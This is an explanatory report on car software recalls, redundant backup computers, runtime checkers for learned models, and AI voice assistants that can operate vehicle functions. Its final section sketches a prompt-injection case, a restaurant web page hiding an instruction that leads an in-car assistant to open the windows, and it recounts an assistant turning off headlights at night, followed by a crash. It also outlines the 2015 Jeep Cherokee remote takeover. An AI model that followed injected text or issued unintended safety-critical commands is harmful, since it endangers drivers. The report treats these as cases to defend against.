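A 2022 Tesla recall covered 129,960 cars from four model lines. The infotainment processor could overheat while the car was fast charging or preparing to, and then slow down or restart. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-296* (2022) states that a slow or blank screen could leave drivers without the rearview camera, windshield controls, warning symbols and drive modes (Drive, Neutral and Reverse). The report lists no loss of braking or steering.

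Battery charging and the camera display probably shared the car's cooling. They need not exchange any data, so an analysis of software alone could easily have missed the connection. Tesla's *Chronology of Defect Determination* (2022) reports that engineers noticed the problem in December 2021, when processors slowed down to prevent heat damage during a routine high-temperature test. Less than two weeks later, a workshop replaced an overheating processor in a customer's Model S. Tesla then looked for a remedy in both the software and the car's thermal system.

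The remedy was an over-the-air update that managed the processor's temperature better. Tesla began sending it on 3 May 2022, the day it filed the recall report. By July 2024, all but 163 of the cars had received a remedy, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V-296* (2024). Few recalls that require a workshop visit could reach so many cars, which supports the carmakers' argument for over-the-air updates.

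Ford had a similar problem on a larger scale. *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display* (autosofttoday, 2026) lists a recall of 849,310 Ford Bronco and Edge vehicles in which an interface module could overheat and shut down, cutting off the rearview camera image.

### A short circuit at startup

In January 2025, Tesla announced a recall of 239,382 cars whose main computer could short-circuit when the car powered up. Engineers had noticed a rise in computer replacements in November 2024. They traced it to a particular combination of software and hardware that could send current backwards through the board in cold weather. This current could short out the primary power component, the secondary one or both, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025).

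The report does not describe the secondary component's purpose. If it was a backup, this was a common-cause failure. A backup on the same board offers little protection against a fault that can destroy both components.

The recall report mentions only one lost function, the rearview camera, because its loss violates a federal standard. Electrek, an electric-car news site, objected that the problem was much larger because it affected the entire computer. Tesla said drivers could still reverse using their mirrors.

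Tesla changed the startup sequence with an over-the-air update, but the update could not repair boards that had already shorted. The company used data from the cars to identify those that showed signs of the failure, and offered to replace their computers. A program that damages the hardware it runs on can disable every partition on that hardware, including those it has no permission to access.

### Overload in dense traffic

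Ford's March 2026 recall addressed a timing failure in a driver-assistance computer. The module processes camera images and, in the affected cars, receives data from five radar sensors. In dense traffic, it could run out of computing capacity and reset because it had too many moving vehicles and pedestrians to track. Ford calls this a "computational overload" in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* (2026).

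Each reset briefly interrupted the rearview camera image and several assistance functions. These functions included pre-collision assist, lane-keeping assist and blind-spot monitoring, according to ConsumerAffairs. After enough resets over several drives, the functions could stay off. The instrument panel could still display warnings such as "Front Camera Fault". Ford reported no loss of ordinary braking or steering.

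Ford's case confirms that software whose running time grows with the number of objects it tracks can fail on the road. It also shows a failure of isolation, because a car does not need to track hundreds of objects to display the view behind it. Giving the tracking software a fixed time budget and the camera display its own partition might have kept the picture on the screen.

Ford's engineers eventually reproduced the fault in real traffic, but not consistently. Most of the warranty claims came from cars used by chauffeur services in certain cities. In April 2025, Ford decided that the fault did not pose an unreasonable risk, because few cars would go through enough resets. It reopened the case in March 2026 after further discussions with NHTSA. Ford still suspected another, unknown cause related to how it had built some of the cars. The remedy was a software update that prevents resets when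 there are too many objects to track.

The initial report covered 339,619 vehicles, but ConsumerAffairs gives a later figure of 254,640.

Resets can also cause problems when they work as designed. In June 2026, Mercedes-Benz recalled 144,049 cars whose infotainment unit reset too often, which briefly blanked the instrument panel. Motor1's *Mercedes Recalls 144,000 Cars For Blank Screens* quotes the recall report's description of the resets as "part of an intended fallback behavior". Restarting is a reasonable way to clear a software fault, but on a shared computer it also interrupts functions that are working properly. Mercedes-Benz had been sending out corrected software since August 2025, and about 62% of the recalled cars already had it.

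### Messages between separate units

Two Jeep recalls from 2025 show how a fault in one function can stop the car, though both involve separate control units rather than a central computer.

In the Jeep Grand Cherokee 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, the processor in the battery control module could become overloaded and reset. During some resets, the hybrid control processor, which helps manage propulsion, misread a signal from the battery module. The car could then lose drive power without warning. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V576* (2025), filed by Jeep's manufacturer, FCA US, covered 91,787 vehicles and did not list any loss of braking or steering.

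The failure began with an overload in the battery module, but FCA US fixed it with new software for the hybrid control processor, which received the module's messages, according to autosofttoday's *Loss of Drive Power*. As on Qantas flight 72, running the sender and receiver on separate computers did not prevent the failure, because the receiver handled a message wrongly. A receiver has to handle a sender that restarts in the middle of a message, whether the two run in separate boxes or in partitions on one chip.

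An attack in 2015 used messages deliberately. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network:

1. They entered the entertainment unit through a service that was open to the network.
2. The unit's main processor could not send messages on the car's data bus directly. However, it could replace the software on a small neighbouring chip that was connected to the bus.
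3. With altered software on that chip, the researchers sent messages to other control units, which accepted them as genuine.

The researchers made the car lose drive power on a motorway and disabled its brakes at low speed. Checks in some of the receiving units limited the attack by blocking the most dangerous commands at higher speeds. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update, and the mobile operator blocked the route the researchers had used. A small chip was supposed to separate the entertainment system from the rest of the car, but the entertainment processor could rewrite the chip's software. A hypervisor would have the same weakness if a guest operating system could change the hypervisor's tables.

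### An update that reached drive power

The Jeep Wrangler 4xe recall began with an over-the-air update on Friday, 10 October 2025. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* describes it as an infotainment update. Over the weekend, owners reported error messages, sudden losses of power while driving and cars that had to be towed to a dealer.

The update affected the telematics module, which connects the car to the mobile network. Communication between this module and the hybrid control processor could remain incomplete, and the processor could then reset while the car was moving. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) identifies 24,238 affected vehicles. It lists loss of drive power as the danger, but not loss of braking or steering.

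The functions shared the update and a message connection. Their two modules had separate processors and memory, yet a change to one stopped the other. Testing the telematics module alone could not have revealed this. The carmaker would have had to test the new version together with the hybrid control processor, including cases where messages arrive late or stop halfway.

The Jeep failures also came close together. The update reached many cars within days, and by 14 October NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. Tesla's flash memory, by contrast, wore out over years, at a rate that depended on the driver. A fault in an update is therefore a common cause of failure across a fleet as well as within a single car. Sending updates to a small group of cars first would limit how many fail together.

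Jeep cancelled the update and automatically restored the earlier software. The recall report describes the interim measure as a change to "backend policy", meaning settings on the company's side of the connection. Jeep contained the fault within days over the same radio link that had spread it. FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) instructed dealers to stop selling the affected cars. *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025) still listed the final remedy as under development after the company had sent interim letters to owners on 20 November.

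### The Toyota throttle dispute

The best-known dispute over memory corruption in a car concerns an engine control unit in its own housing. In the late 2000s, many drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own. Toyota recalled millions of cars for accelerator pedals that could stick or catch on floor mats, but critics suspected the electronic throttle of causing the acceleration.

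NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate. In 2011, the engineers reported finding no electronic fault that could explain the large throttle openings in the complaints, but cautioned that this did not prove no such fault existed. NHTSA regarded the two pedal problems as the only known vehicle defects behind dangerous acceleration and thought many other drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

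Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, reached a different conclusion after studying Toyota's source code. He testified for the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma case about the 2007 crash of a Toyota Camry, which killed one woman and injured another. By his account, a single task in the engine control unit calculated the throttle position and also ran several of the checks meant to catch a throttle fault. A change to one bit in the operating system's data could stop the task, including those checks. The throttle could then stay open while the rest of the engine software kept running.

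Barr also criticized how the memory was protected. He testified that a stack, where a program stores temporary data, could overflow into the operating system's data. NASA's engineers had assumed in their analysis that the main processor's memory could detect and correct changed bits, but Barr said that in the 2005 Camry it could not.

Experts for the plaintiffs deliberately stopped the task in test cars and observed a loss of throttle control, but nobody showed that the task had stopped in the car that crashed. Barr explained that such a failure might leave no record, which makes his theory hard to confirm or refute. Toyota denied that its electronics had caused the crash. In October 2013, the jury awarded $3 million in damages, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

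The verdict suggests that Barr persuaded a civil jury, which only had to find his explanation more likely than not. It does not establish how often Toyota's throttle failed, or whether it ever failed this way outside a test. His criticism of the design is better supported than his explanation of the crash, because a check that runs inside a task cannot protect against that task stopping, whether the task runs on a single control unit or a central computer.

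### Limits of the recall data

NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) notes that manufacturers file recall reports once they have identified a defect or a violation of a standard. These reports are not neutral, because a company has reason to describe the fault narrowly, and some descriptions are too vague to classify. In September 2026, Jaguar Land Rover added 23,677 vehicles to a recall for an error that could cut both drive power and the exterior lights. The loss of both suggests a shared cause, but *Jaguar Land Rover recalls 23,000 SUVs* (Mion, 2026) reports only an "electronic system error".

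The number of cars in a recall is also a poor measure of how many failed. The table gives the figures for six of the recalls. A single failure can appear in more than one kind of record.

| Recall | Vehicles | Share with the defect, as estimated by the company | Failures and complaints on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla 2021, worn memory | 134,951 | 100% | 15,949 incidents by May 2024 |
| Tesla 2022, heat | 129,960 | 1% | 59 warranty claims, 59 field reports |
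| Tesla 2025, short circuit | 239,382 | 2% | 887 warranty claims, 68 field reports |
| Ford 2026, overload | 339,619 in the first report | 100% | 0.9 per 1,000 Lincoln Aviators of model year 2025, by April 2025 |
| Jeep Grand Cherokee 4xe 2025, misread signal | 91,787 | 1% | 526 records of all kinds |
| Jeep Wrangler 4xe 2025, update | 24,238 | 100% | 235 records of all kinds, plus complaints to regulators |

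Ford's 100% is apparently the share of cars that had the faulty software, while Tesla's 1% appears to be the share expected to fail. The incident count for the worn memory comes from an investigation of 158,716 cars, somewhat more than Tesla recalled. None of the companies knew of a crash or injury caused by these faults when they filed their reports. That is reassuring, but in most of the recalls the fault removed a screen image or an assistance function, and an attentive driver can often compensate for that. A sudden loss of drive power on a motorway is more dangerous.

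These figures cannot show whether central computers fail more often than separate units. That would require failure rates for both kinds of car, adjusted for age, distance driven and number of functions. NHTSA did find that Tesla's media computers failed at a much higher rate than the parts in earlier recalls with similar effects. But that compares one worn-out part with other defective parts, so it does not isolate the effect of centralization. A small display unit with the same flash memory could have worn out too.

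Older designs also lost several functions at once. NHTSA's letter to Tesla lists earlier recalls for comparison:

- In the 2014 Ram ProMaster, water around a battery cover in the floor could disable the airbags, brake lights, turn signals and door locks.
- In the 2018 Mazda CX-9, loose connectors could disable a front airbag, the turn signals and the engine's starting system.
- In the 2007–2008 Volvo XC90, the engine control unit could send the climate control unit a shutdown signal when the driver inserted the key.

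A dedicated brake unit can also fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V414* describes one whose software could disable both stability control and electronic brake assist. Separate housings protected functions from some shared causes of failure, but faults could still spread between them through water, wiring and messages.

Better monitoring also makes it harder to compare newer cars with older ones. Tesla and Ford used data sent by their cars to trace faults that were rare or hard to reproduce. Older cars without a data connection may have had similar resets that nobody recorded, so newer designs could appear less reliable only because manufacturers detect more of their failures.

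The biggest gap in this evidence concerns brakes and steering, because none of the 2021 to 2026 recall reports discussed here describes a computer that runs both entertainment and basic brake or steering control. Drivers could still brake and steer in these cases, but that does not show that a hypervisor would protect those functions on a shared chip. GM's central computer, which will combine entertainment with braking and steering, is not due until 2028, so field data will take years to collect.

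## Independent backup channels

In most of these recalls, drivers could still brake and steer because other computers ran those functions. A car whose central computer also controls the brakes needs a backup channel, meaning hardware and software that can take over when the central computer fails, or at least stop the car safely.

How much the backup must do depends on who is driving. With driver assistance, the driver is the backup, and a United Nations regulation on such systems leaves responsibility with the driver. The assistance can therefore be fail-silent, meaning that it switches itself off after a fault, as long as the pedals and steering wheel still work. A system that lets the driver look away from the road has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps driving after a fault until the driver takes over or the car has stopped. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*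 (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) treats this as a choice about hardware, because a backup that only has to stop the car may need fewer sensors and computers than one that has to keep driving.

### A safety island on the same chip

Texas Instruments (2022) calls the small processor with its own clock, voltage and reset on its automotive chips a safety island. The island also has its own peripherals, the circuits that connect a processor to other devices. A takeover could work like this:

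1. While the main processor is healthy, it sends the island a signal at regular intervals.
2. The main processor crashes, and the signals stop.
3. The island, still running, sends the brakes a prepared command through its own peripherals.
4. The island resets the main processor without resetting itself.

The crashed part of the chip must not disturb the island in the meantime. Circuits called firewalls block unauthorized access to the island's memory and devices. The island uses fault-tolerant connections, which Texas Instruments calls isolation gaskets, to reach resources it shares with the rest of the chip. An island usually lacks the computing power to interpret camera images, so it is better suited to stopping the car than to continuing to drive.

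### A second computer

A second computer can take over from the main one if it is ready in time. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) distinguishes a hot standby, which is already running, from a cold standby, which has to start first. Engineers choose between them by comparing how long the car can go without the function with how long the platform takes to recover. The main computer and its hot standby must have separate power supplies.

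*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a BMW design with two channels, each able to drive the car. Both have their own sensors, brake control and power steering. Only the main channel controls the drive unit, because BMW considers a loss of propulsion safe. The Jeep recalls suggest that losing propulsion on a motorway is not always safe.

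Software called arbitration logic determines which channel is in control. In the BMW system, it runs as seven small programs on different control units, and each program signals to the others whether it is ready, active or passive. If an active unit reports a fault or stops sending signals, the others shut down its channel and activate the backup.

This logic is itself a possible common cause of failure, so its safety goal carries ASIL D. Schmid and colleagues checked it with a program that tries every sequence of events a model allows. They covered 48 single faults and 2,256 ordered pairs, and the pairs took seven days on an ordinary computer. They found one theoretical case in which a data bus recovered at a particular moment and two operating modes became active at once. Other methods would probably have missed it. However, the model simplified message timing and assumed that no single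 cause disables both channels.

### Zone controllers that work alone

Zone controllers can keep simple functions running if they contain their own control software. Texas Instruments notes that, outside driver assistance and infotainment, carmakers place real-time control in zone controllers or in small units near the motors. Suppose the central computer crashes at night. A zone controller could respond in three steps:

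1. It notices that the regular messages from the central computer have stopped.
2. It switches to stored settings, with the headlights and hazard lights on.
3. It reads the brake pedal sensor directly and passes the driver's request to the brakes.

GM describes its planned zone units as relaying commands but running no control logic, so they could not serve as the backup. GM will need to put the backup somewhere else.

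An even simpler fallback can stop the car without any working electronics. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (2024) describes a valve that controls the pressure for an emergency stop. While the car is working normally, a computer keeps adjusting the valve to suit the current situation. If all the electronics fail, the car stops with the last setting. The car cannot respond to anything that happens after the failure, so this fallback is a last resort.

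### A checker for a learned model

The backups described so far respond when a computer stops working, but a learned model can also output a dangerous path while running normally. The usual remedy is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verifiable program monitors a complex program that engineers cannot verify, and overrides it when necessary.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a version for obstacle detection. A neural network perceives the road and plans a path. Separately, a program without any learned parts groups lidar measurements into obstacles. Under stated conditions, it is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

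y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 meters. The program then detects everything at least 0.7 meters tall at a distance of 50 meters. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 50 meters from about 80 km/h, ignoring reaction time, so that is the highest speed at which the guarantee protects such an obstacle. If the network misses the obstacle, the checker stops the car.

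Checkers of this kind make cars more cautious. *SafetyNet* (2021) reports that a rule-based layer over a learned planner cut collisions in simulation by 95% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. Bansal and colleagues try to reduce this excess caution in two ways. First, when the checker rejects a plan, it sends the network the limit that the plan broke and requests a new plan. It stops the car only if the new plan also fails. Second, the checker may use the network's lane markings, although safety standards normally forbid checkers from relying on learned outputs.

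The exception covers functions that neither feed the obstacle detector nor depend on it. The argument for it is that the planner already relies on the lane detector, so a lane error could mislead the car anyway. This argument fails if lane and obstacle detection share a feature extractor.

### Why a checker must be simple and separately informed

Suppose a learned model fails to brake once in every 1,000 emergencies. A second network with the same failure rate would not reduce this to one in a million, because networks tend to fail on the same scenes. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, propose pairing a complex channel A with a channel B so simple that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect, meaning that it never fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, give the resulting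 limit:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) · P(B is not perfect)

If the model fails with probability 0.001 and engineers see a 1% chance that the checker contains a fault, the probability that both fail together is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This limit assumes that a faulty checker fails whenever the model does, so engineers don't have to estimate how correlated their failures are. The calculation helps only if the checker is simple, since nobody could be 99% confident that a large neural network never fails. It also covers only missed interventions, not unnecessary braking.

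A perfect program can still receive useless data. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for two situations that require different safe decisions but look similar to the checker:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the risk that the checker permits something unsafe, β is the risk that it blocks something safe, and δ measures how well its data distinguish the safe situation from the unsafe one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose glare makes a road with a pedestrian look exactly like an empty one to the camera. For a checker that uses only this camera, δ is 0, so if it lets the car proceed on 95% of empty roads, it must also let the car proceed in at least 95% of cases with a pedestrian. Adding a radar that raises δ to 0.9 lowers the minimum possible value of α + β from 1 to 0.1.

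A checker offers less protection if the model can keep submitting plans until one passes. If the checker wrongly approves 5% of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one rises to 40% after ten unsafe plans and 92% after 50. Bansal and colleagues can safely request a new plan only because they assume the checker never approves an unsafe one. Wan and colleagues instead have the checker calculate a complete set of safe actions before it considers any proposal. If there is a 5% risk that this set contains an unsafe action, the risk stays at 5% for that decision, however many plans the model submits. The model must also have no other way to control the brakes or steering.

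### What backups still share

Shared causes matter even more for a backup than for the two brake channels in the earlier calculation, because the backup has to work only briefly. Suppose the main and backup computers each fail once per million hours, and the backup has to run for 20 seconds. If the backup was working beforehand, the chance that it fails in those 20 seconds is about one in 180 million. But if 1% of the main computer's failures also disable the backup, the chance that the backup is unavailable when needed rises to about one in 100.

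| Backup | What it may still share | A failure that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety island | Chip package, circuit board, cooling, the car's power feed, chip supplier | The chip overheats or its package cracks |
| Second computer | Sensors, data network, software supplier, updates | The same software error crashes both computers |
| Zone controller | Power feed, network, wires to the lamps and brakes | The central computer keeps sending valid but wrong commands, so the zone controller never switches to its stored settings |
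| Checker | Sensors, processor, speed measurement, brakes | Dirt or fog hides an obstacle from both the model and the checker |

Designers can combine the patterns to cover some of these gaps. A checker on a second computer with its own radar would keep running if the main chip crashed or a camera got dirty, but it would still need working brakes.

### A crash at 130 km/h

*System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) explains that a system must detect a fault and switch to the backup within the fault-tolerant time interval, after which the fault becomes dangerous. In the BMW design, this interval is 200 ms for activating the backup.

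An automated car travelling at 130 km/h, the highest speed *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows for automated lane keeping, covers 36 meters per second. Suppose its central computer sends a status message every 20 ms, and the backup treats the computer as failed after three missing messages, so that a single lost message does not trigger a takeover. The takeover then lasts 50 ms, the target in the 2014 platform design. These figures come from different sources, so the timeline does not describe a particular car.

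| Time after the crash | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The central computer stops | 0 m |
| 60 ms at most | The backup has missed three messages | 2 m |
| 110 ms at most | The backup controls the brakes and steering | 4 m |
| 200 ms | The BMW time limit expires, and braking begins at the latest | 7 m |
| 9.2 s | The car stops after braking at 4 m/s² | 170 m |

The UN regulation sets 4 m/s² as the normal upper limit for such a stop and requires hazard lights. The car may start braking to a halt immediately after a severe failure, which can include the loss of an essential control unit. After a less serious fault, the car must first ask the driver to take over, escalate the warning within 4 seconds, and wait at least 10 seconds before starting the stop. If it kept its speed during that wait, it would travel about 530 meters before coming to a halt. The backup would have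 to follow the lane and avoid other traffic for about 19 seconds, which a safety island without camera processing probably could not do.

The computer crash may also have blanked the screens and silenced the loudspeakers that would normally warn the driver. The regulation allows brief, harder braking as a physical warning, and a backup could do this even if the whole cockpit had failed. Once the car has stopped, it must not move off again without manual input.

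### Designs in production

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, one channel combines data from all sensors and normally plans a comfortable path. Three simpler channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar, check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two detect a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. BMW trained the three channels' networks on separate data to make simultaneous errors less likely. In a simplified version that the paper analyses, each channel also uses the car's own speed, so a wrong speed reading could cause errors in all three.

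A majority vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance chips and software, points out that three systems may propose three different lane shapes, leaving no majority. Its alternative has three parts:

- The primary system plans a path.
- The guardian judges whether that path is safe but does not plan one itself.
- The fallback system plans another path, which the car follows if the guardian rejects the first.

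For a yes-or-no decision, this gives the same result as a majority vote. Mobileye's case for such designs goes back to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). If each of three systems has a probability of at most p of missing a danger, the probability that the majority misses it is at most 3cp². The factor c is 1 if the errors are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. With p = 0.001, the limit is 3 in a million for c = 1 and 30 in a million for c = 10.

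Tesla uses two identical chips on one board. According to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, Tesla said at a 2019 conference that the chips had redundant power supplies, with four cameras on each supply. Each chip received all the data and computed its own plan. If the plans agreed, one chip acted and the other validated the action. A disagreement can expose a fault, but the car needs more information to tell which chip is wrong. An error in the software they share could also make both chips produce the same bad plan.

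Cadence reported from the same talk that the chips could run either redundantly or separately. The hardware therefore makes a backup possible, but the software determines whether the car has one. According to the enthusiast site TeslaMagz, Tesla claims that both sides of its newer AI4 computer run the same tasks and that either can take over immediately. Tesla's *AI Computer Installations* still states that its cars require active supervision, so the driver remains the final backup.

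The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's driving software, which NVIDIA describes as a dual stack. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, while a conventional safety stack, built on NVIDIA's Halos safety system, runs in parallel and keeps the car within defined limits. This resembles the Simplex architecture. But in its announcement, NVIDIA describes two sets of software and does not specify separate chips, power supplies or sensors for them. The CLA's system is also driver assistance, so its developers have not had to show that it can keep driving without a human after a failure.

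### Does centralizing make cars safer?

Supporters of centralization expect fewer failures from loose connectors and damaged wires, faster repairs through software updates, and savings that can pay for backup hardware. The recalls give some support to the first two arguments, but the third depends on whether carmakers spend the savings that way. Ferreira and Fallahi tested ways to simplify a model of an automated car while keeping the functions it would need after a fault. Removing components alone offered little. Moving and merging functions produced more acceptable designs, and the best of them reduced lifetime costs by 5.55%, a modest saving calculated from invented figures rather than data from a real car.

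Critics reply that a fault in a central computer affects more functions at once. Mobileye's *The shift towards centralized intelligence* (2025) warns that if carmakers merge everything on one platform, a later update could unintentionally affect braking. Mobileye sells a design that keeps driving functions on its own chips, so it has an interest in this argument. But the Jeep Wrangler recall, in which an update to a communications module cut drive power, shows the concern is realistic.

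Backups both reduce and increase the amount of evidence engineers need, so their net effect is harder to judge. In a BMW example, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If their errors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, roughly 100 times as much data. But testing the sensors separately requires less data only if their errors are independent, which the engineers also have to demonstrate.

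BMW could not lower the ASIL of the individual channels either. ISO 26262 allows that only if each channel can meet the original safety requirement alone, and none of them detects every obstacle. BMW therefore has to develop three channels at the full ASIL, plus the logic that chooses between them. Schmid and colleagues found that writing precise requirements for that logic took much longer than building the model, and that the requirements had to be revised whenever the system changed. Frequent over-the-air updates would multiply this work unless the backup stays the same when the main software changes.

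Most cars with separate control units have a brake backup that needs no computer. If the electronics fail, pressing the pedal still pushes hydraulic fluid to the wheels. A central computer could be safer than many separate units if the carmaker keeps this hydraulic connection or adds a second channel with its own power, sensors and software. The car will probably be less safe if the carmaker replaces the connection with electrical signals and relies on one chip.

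## AI agents that can operate a vehicle

AI agents turn loosely worded speech into instructions for the car, which makes it more likely that the car's computer will carry out a valid command the driver never meant to give. A backup computer does not prevent this because it takes over only when the main one fails.

### From a sentence to a control unit

Google gives an example of how its language model, Gemini, works in cars. A driver remarks that it is foggy and freezing, and Gemini turns up the heat and switches on the window defroster. Designs differ, but such a request typically passes through five steps:

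1. **Speech recognition.** Software converts the sound into text.
2. **Language model.** The model works out what the driver wants and writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and its settings, such as "defroster, front, on".
3. **Service interface.** This software offers the car's functions to other programs under fixed names. It rejects calls to functions that don't exist and settings outside the permitted range.
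4. **Permission check.** Fixed rules determine whether this program may use this function now, given the car's speed or gear, for example.
5. **Control unit.** The responsible unit switches on the heating element and reports back.

The model can choose the wrong function at step 2 and still produce a complete, correctly formatted call. Checksums and counters will not catch the error, and neither will a hypervisor, because the assistant is allowed to send such calls. The permission check is usually the last chance to block a driving command that the model has issued in response to a comfort request.

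An attacker can also cause the mistake through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page, and that the model then follows. Suppose the assistant looks up a restaurant whose web page contains an instruction to open all the car's windows. A rule that checks only whether the assistant may open windows would allow the command.

*CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check for agents that defend vehicles against cyberattacks. Before each action, fixed rules check that the agent is allowed to pursue the task, that the action fits the task, that every input behind the action came from an authenticated source, and that the action sends data only to trusted destinations. The authentication requirement would block the window command. A second language model also judges whether the action fits the task and can block it,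 but cannot override a refusal by the rules. The main benchmark measures how many flaws the system finds in vehicle code, so it gives little evidence of how reliably these checks block bad actions.

### Reading lights and headlights

On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co Z20, a Chinese electric crossover, hit a motorway guardrail after its voice assistant turned off the headlights at night. Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reports that the request was to turn off the reading lights. The system interpreted "all reading lights" as "all vehicle lights", according to Internet Info Agency (2026). No later check stopped the mistaken command from reaching the headlights.

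Other drivers then tried similar commands in their own cars. The table shows what happened when they asked their cars to turn off the headlights. Most of these results come from Internet Info Agency (2026).

| Car | Response to the voice command |
|---|---|
| Zeekr models | Turned the headlights off while driving, after "turn off all lights" |
| Deepal S05 | Turned the headlights off |
| Tesla | Told the driver to park first |
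| Xiaomi | Obeyed only in Park |
| XPeng | Obeyed only through a shortcut that the owner had set up |
| Lynk & Co Z20, after an update | Refused while the car was moving |

*Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) also reports that most cars blocked explicit requests to turn off the headlights, but some obeyed vague ones about "all lights". This suggests that the cars checked the wording of the request or the name of the function, not which lamps would go out. A rule enforced at the lamps would avoid this weakness, because it could keep the headlights on whenever the car is moving in the dark, whatever the request and whichever program sent it. Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) describes checks of this kind, which use speed and time of day to reject a command or require a second confirmation.

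Internet Info Agency links the crash to the Z20's centralized electronics, which initially did not adequately separate permissions for safety-critical functions. Centralization made the error possible, because an old headlight switch only opened or closed a circuit. But Tesla's cars are also highly centralized and rejected the command, so the Z20's lack of a rule blocking it probably mattered more than the number of computers.

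Global Times reports that attempts to turn the headlights back on before the crash failed. Owners of the brand told Gasgoo that pulling and holding the high-beam lever would have forced the lights on, but a driver in sudden darkness is unlikely to think of an undocumented trick. Turning headlights on at night is rarely dangerous, so a car could accept that command from any source while restricting commands to turn them off.

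Lynk & Co apologized the next day and sent out an over-the-air update. While the car is moving, drivers can now turn the headlights off only by hand.

### What assistants on sale in 2026 may control

Gemini began to replace Google Assistant in cars with Google's built-in software on 30 April 2026 (Agnihotri, 2026, *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*). GM alone planned to bring it to about 4 million vehicles in the United States, according to S&P Global's *General Motors to update model year 2022 and newer vehicles in US*. Google says Gemini can adjust the climate, seats and defroster and control Google's own apps, such as navigation. The functions vary by carmaker. On its help page, Google warns users not to rely on Gemini for safety-related matters.

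Comfort functions are hard to separate from safety functions. Losing the defroster controls was one of the safety effects in Tesla's 2021 recall, though drivers may think of the defroster as part of the heating. If an assistant misunderstood "it's too warm in here" and turned the defroster off, the windshield could fog up.

Chinese carmakers give assistants a wider reach. Gasgoo's *Automakers' AI Deployment* (2026) quotes the supplier of ByteDance's Doubao model as saying it was in more than 7 million vehicles by September 2026. In the Roewe Jia Yue 07, the Doubao assistant connects to vehicle controls, navigation and driver assistance, and can read hundreds of vehicle signals. Gasgoo's *Roewe Jia Yue 07 Debuts Doubao Cockpit Assistant* (2026) does not list the commands the assistant may give to driver assistance, so it is unclear whether it can change settings such as the cruise control's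 set speed or only read them.

Some permissions depend on who is speaking and whether the car is moving. *科技观察丨AI上车，让汽车学会“察言观色”* (北京日报, 2026) gives the example of a tailgate that opens by voice only if the car is parked and recognizes the speaker.

SAIC, which makes Roewe cars, is exploring a design that divides work between several agents. Meng Chao, who leads its intelligent software center, described the plan in Gasgoo's *SAIC's Meng Chao* (2026). One system agent interprets requests, plans tasks and resolves conflicts. Below it, separate agents handle the cabin, driving, vehicle control and energy through the car's software services. In Meng's example, a driver asks the car to keep quiet for a sleeping child, find an open pharmacy on the way and give a reminder near the destination, a single request that involves the cabin, the route and outside services.

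Meng says the design does not let a large model control the vehicle directly, because the lower agents and the services maintain the safety boundaries. This protection is weaker if a lower agent is itself a language model, because it would not apply a fixed check and a carmaker would struggle to show that it meets a high ASIL. The services would then have to enforce the boundaries on their own.

Passengers in Waymo's Ojai robotaxis can ask Gemini to change the temperature, but Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) states that Gemini runs "entirely independently of the Waymo Driver", the software that drives the car. Google does not say whether the two run on separate chips.

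### Where the assistants run

Carmakers publish less about where these models run than about what they can do. Gemini's availability depends partly on the data plan, and GM's version uses its OnStar connection, which suggests that at least some of the processing happens in the cloud. Meng describes future SAIC vehicles that combine models in the car with models in the cloud. Qualcomm says its chips in the Leapmotor D19 can run a cockpit model alongside a driving model, so that car has the hardware for an assistant that shares a chip with driver assistance.

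A cloud model puts no load on the car's memory, but it depends on a radio connection. A model on the cockpit chip works without a connection, such as in a tunnel, and puts no load on driver assistance if that runs on a separate chip. If the two share a chip, the model's memory traffic can delay driving functions, as the measurements on unified memory showed. Where the model runs does not change what the assistant is permitted to do, so even a cloud model can turn off the headlights if the car accepts its command.

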